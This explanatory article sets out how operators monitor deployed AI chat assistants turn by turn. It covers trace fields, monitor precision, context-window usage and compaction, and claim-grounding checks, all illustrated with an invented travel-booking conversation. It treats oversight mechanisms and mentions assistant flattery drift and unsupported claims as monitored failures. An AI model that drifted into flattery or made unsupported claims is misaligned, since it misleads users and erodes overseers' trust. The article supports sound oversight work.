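# Real-time monitoring of AI assistant conversations: the signals tracked at each turn and what they show

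## What happens in a turn, and how to read a monitor's score

A chat assistant is a language model that a company has connected to a chat window, and often to other software that lets it search documents, change a booking or make a payment. Companies that run these assistants attach monitors, which are programs that score a turn or a whole conversation for a given problem. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in reply. Monitors commonly track unsupported claims (statements supported by neither the assistant's source texts nor known facts), drift away from what the user currently wants, the amount of text the model has to read, changes in the assistant's manner such as growing flattery, and the harm its actions could do. Monitoring is real-time when the scores arrive during the conversation, or soon enough afterwards for someone to step in.

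Testing before release cannot replace this. A language model may handle the same request differently on two occasions, and users bring situations that no test contained. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give both reasons. Their report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

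- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

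Unsupported claims and goal drift belong mostly under functionality, with some overlap with human factors. Workshop participants also raised flattery under human factors. A dangerous action is a security problem if an attacker prompted it and a functionality problem if the assistant made a mistake. Large-scale impacts are hardly visible in a single conversation.

Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". One workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The obstacles they list include logs scattered across many machines and a shortage of ground truth, meaning examples with trustworthy labels against which to check a score. Most of this is practitioners' opinion, recorded in notes by NIST staff, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. It is good evidence of what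 people in the field find hard, but it doesn't measure how often monitors fail.

### An invented conversation

The same invented conversation will serve as the example throughout. A traveller writes to a travel-booking assistant. In turn 1 the user wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday, for at most 50 euros and with an aisle seat. The assistant reads the fare rules and correctly gives a change fee of 30 euros. In turn 2 the user raises the limit to 80 euros and drops the aisle seat. The assistant offers a Saturday flight and adds that the fare includes a checked bag, for which the fare rules offer no support. In turn 3 the user asks for Sunday instead, and the assistant lists two Sunday flights. In turn 4 the user tells the assistant to book the cheaper one, and the assistant books the Saturday flight, on a non-refundable fare. By then the conversation fills 12,000 of the 200,000 tokens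 that the model can read at once. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word.)

Two of the four invented turns are bad, and a monitor can't detect either fault from that turn's messages alone. In turn 2, the sentence about the bag is plausible, and only a comparison with the fare rules shows that it is wrong. In turn 4, the user's message doesn't mention a day, so the monitor also needs turn 3 to detect the fault in the reply.

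### One turn, step by step

When a message arrives, the application (the ordinary software around the model) first assembles the text the model will read. This normally contains the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier messages, any documents the application has looked up, and the new message. The model itself keeps no memory between calls, so the application has to send the history again each time. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can read when it writes its reply.

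Looking up documents is called retrieval. Fare rules can run to many pages, so the application usually passes on only the relevant parts. In one common method, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The application does the same with the user's question, ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's list, and copies the top few into the context window. If this search had missed the passage with the 30-euro fee in the invented turn 1, the reply might have been wrong even if the model had read everything it received correctly.

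A tool call works differently, because the model only produces text. To look for flights, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a route and a date. The application runs the search, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The model then writes either another request or its reply to the user. One turn can thus contain several model calls, and the user normally reads only the text at the end. In the invented turn 4, the expensive step, the booking, happens before that text is written. The model writes a booking request with Saturday's date, the application carries it out, and the model then writes a confirmation.

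The trace is the stored record of the conversation's turns, retrieved texts, tool calls and scores. Engineers build it from spans, each of which records the start and end of one operation, along with some descriptive fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe separate spans for calling a model, retrieving texts and running a tool.

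### The per-turn record

Anyone building a monitor has to decide early what to record about each turn, because they can't later score data the application didn't store. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields for generative AI, includes most of the fields required to compute the signals.

| What to record | OpenTelemetry field | What a monitor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and reply identifiers | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.response.id` | Joining turns into a conversation; tying a score to the reply it concerns |
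| Position of the turn | None; add a turn number | Comparing a reply with earlier requests |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Separating a change of model from other causes |
| Instructions and messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Goal drift, character drift, unsupported claims |
| Retrieval | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Checking claims against source texts |
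| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Action risk |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Context usage |
| Size of the context window | None; add it for each model | Context usage |
| User's approval of an action | None; add it | Action risk |
| Monitor's result | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | Alerts, dashboards and later checks |

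Several of these fields are easy to get wrong. The conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for a retrieved document. The identifier is little help in checking a claim if the airline has since revised its fare rules, so the record should also keep the passage as the model received it. The input token count should already include tokens that the provider served from a cache, so a builder who adds the cached tokens counts them twice. The conversation identifier can be missing, because an application that manages its own chat history has to supply it. Without it, turn 4 in the invented example is an isolated request to book "the cheaper one".

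The default settings are the larger problem. OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out instructions, messages and replies unless the operator opts in, because such content is sensitive and often large. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. A default trace of the invented turn 4 would therefore show that a booking tool ran, how long it took and that it returned no error, but not which day the assistant booked. Operators can record no content, record it directly in the spans, or keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. A monitor of claims or goals can hardly work without recorded content, and recording it raises privacy questions that come up again with human review.

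OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a standard event for recording a monitor's output. The event is attached to the model call being judged and contains the name of the measure and, where they apply, a number, a label and a written explanation. According to the same page, a value of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. A score is close to useless a month later without the monitor's name, scale and threshold. The conventions have no fields for scale or threshold, so the builder should store both.

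None of these field names is final. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old pages, directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. He also notes that the standard only transports evaluation results, which other software has to produce. The fields have already changed often, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. Both accounts come from companies with products to sell, but there is little reason to doubt their dates and version numbers. The practical answer is to choose one version, write it into the record, and test before upgrading.

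### When a monitor runs, and who runs it

A monitor that runs during generation receives the reply while the model is still writing it, or a tool request before the application carries it out, and can stop either one. In the invented turn 4, the fare is non-refundable, so a monitor could have protected the traveller's money only at this point. The user has to wait while the check runs, and a monitor that has read only half a reply can misjudge a sentence that the next one would have qualified.

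Other monitors run just after the reply. Langfuse's *What is LLM Observability and LLM Monitoring?*, the documentation of an open-source monitoring product, describes the usual arrangement. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) automatically scores live traces as they arrive, for instance by marking true or false whether a reply contains a fabricated statement. The judge grades the complete reply, and the user doesn't have to wait for the score. The score comes too late to prevent anything within the turn, but in the invented example there would still have been time after turn 2 to withdraw the remark about the bag before the traveller paid for anything.

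Batch monitors review stored conversations hours or days later. They can use slower, more expensive models and read a conversation from beginning to end, which helps with problems that build up gradually. Only later users benefit. Alerts on averages fall between checks on single replies and reviews of large batches. Langfuse, for example, can notify a team when the share of replies with a detected problem exceeds a limit within a time window. Such an alert suits a fault that affects many conversations at once, such as an outdated copy of the fare rules, but would probably miss one wrong Saturday booking.

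How often to monitor is unsettled. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" It would be sensible to check payments quickly and conversation more slowly, because a minute's delay in correcting an error is usually acceptable in conversation but often too long for a payment.

The information available to a monitor depends on who runs it. The developer, who trained the model, can read its internal activations, which some detection methods need, but seldom has the airline's fare rules or booking records. The deploying company has the rules, the tool logs and the customer's identity, but if it rents the model from a developer, it usually can't access the internals. Users have only the chat and perhaps a bank statement, though they know best what they wanted. According to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers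 do not know how customers use their models unless a deploying company monitors that use and passes the information on. Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question.

Even within one company, what a monitor can detect depends on where it collects its data. Many firms route their model traffic through a gateway, a single point that forwards requests to different providers. Wang, whose employer sells gateways, concedes that they do not record retrieval or tool calls made inside the application. A monitor that uses only gateway data could miss the invented booking.

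### Reading the score

Most monitors produce a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any turn that scores above it. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance of a problem only if someone has checked that about 83 in 100 turns with scores near 0.83 had a problem.

Four rates describe how flags relate to real problems:

- The base rate is the share of turns that are bad before any monitor looks at them.
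- Recall is the share of bad turns that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good turns that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real problems.

An employee who sees a flag needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall and the false-positive rate are easy to mistake for this, but they describe how often the monitor flags turns whose true state is already known, and the employee doesn't know the true state of the flagged turn.

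For example, a monitor with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% might check 10,000 turns, of which 100 (1%) are bad and 9,900 are good.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad turns | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good turns | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,060 | 8,940 | 10,000 |

The monitor raises 1,060 flags, and 70 of them are right. Precision is 70 / 1,060, or 6.6%. Somebody who reads every flag goes through about fifteen to find one bad turn. In general,

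precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The reason is easier to see with odds. There is 1 bad turn for every 99 good ones. A flag is seven times as likely on a bad turn as on a good one (70% against 10%), so there are 7 bad turns for every 99 good ones among those flagged, which gives the same 6.6% as before. A flag therefore raises the chance of a problem from 1% to nearly 7%. That may well justify a low-effort response, such as asking the traveller to confirm the date, but it would be a poor reason to block the reply.

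A builder who wants better precision here should reduce false flags first. Perfect recall, with everything else unchanged, would give 100 true flags among 1,090, or 9.2%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would give 70 true flags among 169, or 41%. The false-positive rate has such a large effect because it applies to the 9,900 good turns. False flags also accumulate over a long conversation.

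Published precision figures can mislead because they depend on the share of bad turns in the test set. If a vendor tested this same monitor on a set in which half the turns were bad, its precision would be 87.5%, but a customer with a base rate of 1% would still get 6.6%. Accuracy, the share of all turns that the monitor classifies correctly, is also misleading. At the 1% base rate, this monitor's accuracy is 89.8%, while a monitor that never raised a flag would score 99%.

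Estimating these rates requires labels, and labelling is the weakest part of practice. If employees read only the flagged turns, they can calculate precision but not recall, because the 30 missed turns are among the 8,940 that nobody read. Rao and colleagues describe this shortage of ground truth. According to research they cite, labels for live systems are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Many papers report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, a single figure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A more lenient threshold generally raises both. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad turn gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5, and a monitor that ranks every bad turn above every good one has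 an AUC of 1.

For example, suppose two bad turns score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good turns score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one bad and one good turn. The bad turn with 0.9 outscores all three good turns, and the bad turn with 0.4 outscores two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors across test sets but a weak guide to how well any one of them will work in practice. If the monitor in the 10,000-turn example gave only yes-or-no answers, its AUC would be a respectable 0.80, but 93 of every 100 flags would still be false. AUC also averages over thresholds that no company would use, including those that flag half of all good turns. Recall at a false-positive rate the company can tolerate is more useful for choosing between two monitors.

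## Measuring how full the context window is

Context usage is the share of the context window that a conversation fills at a given turn. It makes a good first signal because software can count it, whereas a monitor can only estimate the other signals. The basic formula is

context usage = (input tokens + output tokens) / window size.

In the invented conversation, turn 4 fills 12,000 of the context window's 200,000 tokens, or 6%. Most mistakes with this signal come from counting the wrong tokens or inferring too much from the percentage.

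### Counting the tokens

Input means everything the application sends, including tool results and images, according to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. Output includes the reply and any reasoning tokens, the text that many models generate to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines the window in the same way. Reasoning takes up room in the window even if users never see it. In one example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a monitor that counted only the visible text would miss most of the output.

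Providers can store the repeated beginning of a prompt and charge less for reusing it, but these cached tokens still occupy the context window. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, so adding them again would count them twice. Anthropic splits the input across three fields (`input_tokens`, `cache_read_input_tokens` and `cache_creation_input_tokens`), which the builder has to add together. If 10,500 of the 11,200 input tokens in the invented turn 4 came from Anthropic's cache, a monitor that used only `input_tokens` would report usage below 1%. A builder can check that the recorded input is the full total by sending one cached request. OpenTelemetry's output field should also include reasoning tokens.

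Every model call resends the history, so adding the input counts for the booking request and the confirmation in the invented turn 4 would nearly double the apparent usage. The monitor should instead use the input count from the largest single call in the turn.

The sum across calls still helps track cost. If a conversation grows by k tokens per turn and each turn needs one call, the total input after n turns is k × n(n + 1) / 2. At 2,000 tokens per turn, 50 turns add up to 2.55 million input tokens, although the last call contains only 100,000. Caching lowers the price of those tokens without reducing their number.

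Providers don't normally report how much of the input consists of instructions, history or retrieved text. The application assembled that input, though, so it can run each part through the provider's token counter. The parts may not add up exactly to the provider's total, because formatting adds a few tokens. For the invented turn 4, the result might be:

| Part | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
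| Standing instructions and tool definitions | 3,500 | 1.75% |
| Messages so far | 900 | 0.45% |
| Retrieved fare rules | 4,600 | 2.3% |
| Tool output (flight lists, booking result) | 2,200 | 1.1% |
| Reasoning and reply | 800 | 0.4% |
| Total | 12,000 | 6% |

This breakdown shows a builder where to save space. Here the obvious place is the fare rules. Shortening the messages would save very little and could remove the request for Sunday.

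The window size depends on the model. Anthropic lists one million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for the others, so the same conversation could fill 1.2% of one window or 6% of another. The number of tokens in a text also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)*, a vendor's page that relays Anthropic's figures, puts a million tokens at about 555,000 words with the newer tokenizer and about 750,000 words on models before Opus 4.7. The same text therefore takes about 35% more tokens with the newer tokenizer, so a conversation that filled 60% of a window on an older model would fill about 81% of a window of the same size on a newer one.

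The context window must also have room for the model's answer. OpenAI recommends that teams new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, and adjust the figure as they learn what their prompts require. A dashboard should show the room left, which is the window size minus the reserve and the tokens already used. In the invented conversation, that is 163,000 tokens. Apart from the fixed instructions, the conversation has grown by about 2,100 tokens per turn, so at this rate it has room for more than 70 more turns. A single long document could use up much of that room.

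### What happens near the limit

Some failures at the context limit are easy to notice. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the reply runs out of room, the newer Claude models stop writing and the API reports the full window as the reason. OpenAI marks such a reply as incomplete and warns that the model may run out of room before it writes any visible text, in which case the company running the assistant pays for reasoning tokens and the user receives nothing.

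Truncation is harder to notice, because the software drops part of the history and the conversation continues. According to the *OpenAI Responses API Reference*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's settings, the API returns an error by default when the input is too long, but an operator can choose automatic truncation instead. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can remove the oldest content first. Early messages often contain the user's conditions. In a much longer version of the invented conversation, the 80-euro limit from turn 2 would disappear before the later small talk.

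Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic process in which the model writes a summary once the input exceeds a set number of tokens, the API stores it in a special block, and the reply continues from there. On later requests the API drops everything before that block. Several products start compaction at a fixed share of the window. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, gives a default of 90%, and Docker uses the same figure for its agents. AWS's *Compaction* gives a minimum trigger of 50,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service.

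Other settings clear only certain kinds of content. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the API can remove old tool results and old reasoning before the prompt reaches the model. This saves space with little loss, but it can separate a claim from its source. If the travel assistant had fetched the fare rules through a tool, clearing old results could remove the rules but leave the assistant's unsupported sentence about the checked bag in the history.

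After any of these events, the stored conversation differs from the text the model received. An employee who later opens the full trace might find a clear request for Sunday and conclude that the model ignored it, when in fact a summary had left it out. For each event, the monitor should therefore record:

- the turn, the kind of event and the setting that triggered it
- the token count before and after
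- the messages, tool results or reasoning that the software removed
- the summary, if the provider makes it readable, and the prompt that produced it

Summaries leave things out. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a custom summary prompt when the default summary drops something a later turn needs, and it describes a way to keep recent turns word for word. A token count doesn't measure whether a summary preserves the user's latest wishes, which is partly a question of goal drift.

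The monitor can't inspect OpenAI's compacted item because it is encrypted. The company running the monitor can still keep its own copy of the original messages. It could ask the model, in a separate copy of the compacted conversation, to list the user's current requirements, and compare the answer with the originals. This requires an extra call and is only an indirect test.

Compaction can also lose tools and settings. If a developer adds a tool during a conversation and then triggers OpenAI's compaction manually, the application has to supply that tool again. OpenAI also warns that on models 6.2 and later, reusing a compaction made with custom instructions can cause later reasoning to disappear. In *Compact a Response with Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that compaction ran but did not seem to persist in the conversation. A single report doesn't establish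 a general fault, but if the input count doesn't fall on the turn after a compaction, the compaction probably had no effect.

### Why accuracy can fall much earlier

A model can accept a long text and still handle it badly. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) provided the best-known early evidence, showing that models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. Many builders concluded that important text should go near the beginning or end.

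Later tests suggest that length itself is the more general concern. *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Its publisher, Chroma, makes search software for AI applications, so it has some interest in showing that long inputs work poorly. In the main experiments, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the models about that sentence. They kept the question and the sentence the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text, using eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence.

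Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference in this test. Position did matter when Chroma asked models to copy a long run of repeated words with one odd word in it, as models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early. The 2023 finding still holds for some tasks, but moving important text to the start or end of the input does not reliably help.

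Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. One distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. One of the distractors gave advice that its speaker had since rejected. The Saturday flight in the invented conversation is similar, since it closely resembles the right answer but is out of date.

The Chroma test closest to a chat assistant used questions about earlier conversations. The researchers compared 306 full histories, averaging about 113,000 tokens, with prompts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant passages. Every model did better on the short versions. Models that could reason before answering improved on both versions when they did so, but a gap remained. In one failure, a Claude model replied that the chat history didn't contain two dates, although both were there.

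That comparison doesn't show whether the models failed to find the relevant passage or found it and used it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and unrelated essays in between. In a separate run on the same problems, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly.

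Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a stated context limit of 128,000 tokens, could perfectly recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues then replaced the distracting essays with blank space, and Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task. When they blocked the model from processing the filler at all, leaving only the distance between the facts and the question, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. Putting the facts directly before the question didn't prevent the losses either. Du and colleagues link the effect to a bias that models acquire in training, but they don't demonstrate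 the mechanism.

The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on multiple-choice questions and 7 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on the mathematics. The loss of 13.9% to 85% reported in the abstract is therefore a poor guide to these two models. The figures for Claude are doubtful because the results for two quite different tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

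None of these numbers are for a current frontier model. Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, in documentation that covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives no scores. New models probably still have the problem, but a company has to test the model it uses to find out how large the problem is and at what length it begins.

### Effective context length

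The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a chosen standard on a given task. It depends on the task as much as on the model. Du and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs:

| Input length (tokens) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 90.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
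| Second task | 71.2% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 63.2% |

If scores must stay within 4 points of the score at 4K, the effective length is 128K on the first task and 32K on the second. A single warning level would be too strict for the first task or too lenient for the second.

The 90% defaults are a sensible way to leave time to compact a conversation before it overflows. But they have little basis as warnings about accuracy, since 90% means 180,000 tokens in one window and 900,000 in another.

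A company can set a better level by repeating these experiments on its own work. The travel company could collect 400 short conversations with known correct answers, such as the day the traveller currently wants to fly. It would lengthen each one with material typical of its real conversations, such as old flight lists, fare rules and withdrawn requests, while keeping the question and correct answer the same at every length. Blank space would be easier to add but would probably make the test too easy. The company would also decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

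Suppose accuracy is 96% at 4,000 tokens, 94% at 32,000 and 90% at 64,000, and the company accepts a loss of up to 3 points. The warning level is 32,000 tokens, or 16% of the 200,000-token window. With 400 conversations, each score has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so the drop from 96% to 94% could be chance, but the drop to 90% is clear. Comparing each conversation's results at two lengths is more precise than comparing the average scores. The company should store the warning level in tokens and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the standing instructions.

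Live traffic is a poor substitute for this test. Long conversations often involve difficult requests or earlier mistakes, so a higher error rate among them doesn't prove that length caused the errors.

When a conversation passes the warning level, the application can shorten what the model has to read. Du and colleagues asked models to recite the relevant facts first, then solve the problem using only what they had recited. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on the RULER tasks. The method depends on an accurate recital, so if the travel assistant recited Saturday as the current request, the shorter prompt would contain the same mistake.

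### The gauge at turn 4

When the assistant books the wrong flight in the invented conversation, the gauge correctly shows 6%. The conversation is well below the invented warning level of 32,000 tokens, and the software has not truncated or compacted anything. The reading helps narrow down the cause of the error. The request for Sunday was in the text the model received, so lost text can't explain the booking.

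The gauge can't show whether the model used that request. A low reading also doesn't prove that length played no part. Llama lost accuracy within 7,000 tokens, although a stronger model would probably handle 12,000. The gauge counts the withdrawn request for Saturday the same way as the current request for Sunday, and a larger window would lower the percentage but leave both requests in place. To catch the error before the payment, a monitor would have to compare the date in the booking request with the date the traveller wants now.

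## Checking claims against a source text

When an assistant answers from documents, a monitor can run a grounding check, which compares the reply with those documents. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces a public benchmark for these checks, defines the task as deciding whether a given text logically supports a given statement. A reply that passes can still be false if the text itself is false.

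Models can make unsupported claims even when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites figures that the software company Vectara published in October 2026 on models summarising a supplied document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models weren't consistently better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

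### Splitting the reply into claims

A monitor that judges a whole reply at once can easily miss a single wrong detail in otherwise accurate text. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own system, which checks a summary piece by piece, on news articles paired with multi-sentence summaries. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary whole. The system also consults other models, so splitting the summaries explains only part of the gain.

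Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a splitting method from Microsoft Research. It has four steps:

1. Ordinary software cuts the answer into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each.
2. A language model discards sentences with nothing to verify, and trims the unverifiable parts of others.
3. The model looks for ambiguous words and resolves them from the question and the surrounding text. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it drops the sentence.
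4. The model rewrites what remains as claims that make sense on their own, usually with inferred details in square brackets.

Claimify takes one question and its answer, so a builder using it on a chat assistant has to add the earlier turns. Suppose the reply in turn 2 of the invented conversation reads, "There is a seat on the 10:15 flight on Saturday. Its fare includes a checked bag, and the change fee is still 30 euros. Shall I book it?" The final question contains nothing to verify. "Its" refers to the 10:15 flight, as the previous sentence shows. Understanding "the change fee" requires turn 1, where the traveller asked to move a Friday flight to Saturday.

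These details can change the verdict. If the monitor shortened the second claim to "the fare includes a checked bag", a rule about a more expensive fare might appear to support it. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only when adding it would change the verdict. A builder can test for this by checking a sample of claims twice, once as extracted and once with every available detail added, and counting how often the verdicts differ.

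Splitting a sentence can also drop a condition, for example by turning "The bag is free if you book today" into "The bag is free". The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore tells the model to identify relationships within a sentence before splitting it. According to *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a bad split can lead to a wrong final verdict even if the monitor judges every resulting claim correctly.

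Errors in splitting an answer into claims seem to be rare in ordinary prose. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that made no sense without it. Those claims came from only 15 long answers, though. Chat is probably harder, since the meaning of a short reply often depends on several earlier messages. The monitor should also record every sentence it drops as ambiguous, because the score would otherwise leave no trace of it. An ambiguous sentence about baggage, for example, can still mislead a traveller.

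### Matching claims to passages

For each claim, the monitor looks for the passages most likely to settle it, often with the same kind of embedding search that the assistant uses. It should search tool results too, because in turn 2 of the invented example only the flight list can confirm that a seat is free. It should also search passages from earlier turns. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test set of conversations about Korean finance, replaces the retrieved passages at every turn instead of accumulating them. This keeps the test simple, but a monitor that did the same could lose the fare rules from turn 1 and flag the correct 30-euro fee.

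For the invented turn 2, the result is:

| Claim | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A seat is free on the 10:15 flight on Saturday | Flight list from the search tool | Supported |
| The fare on the [10:15 Saturday] flight includes a checked bag | Fare rules, which have no passage granting one | Unsupported |
| The fee for changing [the Friday flight to Saturday] is 30 euros | Fare rules on changes | Supported |

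Many benchmarks use a single label for claims that the source text contradicts and claims that it doesn't address. A monitor should store the two separately, as *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) does. A contradiction means that the reply or the source is wrong, whereas a claim the source doesn't address may only mean that the evidence is somewhere else.

### Small models, LLM judges and token-level detectors

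An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It reads a passage and a claim and returns a label or a probability, without an explanation. MiniCheck is a well-known example. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a small version of it correctly classified 83.1% of about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for the much larger GPT-4o.

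In 2026 several companies released decision models, which answer any closed question with a probability instead of text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models now hold the top five places on LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard. The alternative is to give the passage and the claim to an LLM judge, which costs more but can explain its verdict.

The leaderboard ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The best published average is about 79.5%, and the leading systems are within about a point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson compared two decision models with a general frontier model on 2,992 claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims.

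| Test | Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,992 claims | Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| 2,992 claims | Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| 2,992 claims | General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| 495 claims | Jev | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| 495 claims | GPT-6 Astra | 73.4% | 85.9% |

The last column is recall, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus the column before it. The two tests average their results differently, so only rows from the same test are comparable. In both tests, the general model catches more unsupported claims but also wrongly rejects more supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checking product, and Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells document-based assistants, but both pairs published unfavorable results for cheap checkers, including the ones they use.

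Benchmark labels are imperfect. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these examples, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. It was particularly weak on claims that require several steps of reasoning. "The change fits your 80-euro limit" is such a claim, because the checker has to add the fee to any difference in fare. Seo and colleagues used LLMs to find the suspect labels, which may have biased the corrected set somewhat in favour of LLM judges.

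Checking 1,000 claims costs about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, according to calculations by do Rosario and Atef. For 10,000 turns with three claims each, that would be $1.44 or $268. They also tried accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to Astra, which cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and matched Astra's overall accuracy. However, this combination let through 19.2% of unsupported claims, against 14.1% for Astra alone, and sending the same share of claims to Astra at random gave similar accuracy. A company could instead use Astra for claims where mistakes have serious consequences, such as those about prices, baggage and refunds.

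There is less evidence on how long these checks take. Do Rosario and Atef did not measure it. In *InFi-Check* (2026), a fine-tuned checker that writes out its reasoning took 34 to 38 seconds on long documents with long claims, and commercial frontier models took around 50. Both are too slow to run before a chat reply is sent, though short claims should take less time. *PremiseCheck* (2026) splits comments in peer reviews of research papers into their premises. It matched GPT-5.5, which judged each comment whole, at about half the cost. A version without a reasoning step took less than half the time. These figures don't transfer directly to a travel assistant, so a builder has to time the check on real replies.

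Token-level detectors skip the splitting step and score each token of the answer. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses a small model, trained on labelled examples, that takes the source text, question and answer and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. The software then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span. In the invented turn 2, it would ideally highlight only "includes a checked bag". The published version accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the fare rules in the invented conversation are 4,600 tokens long, so the monitor would have to select passages first.

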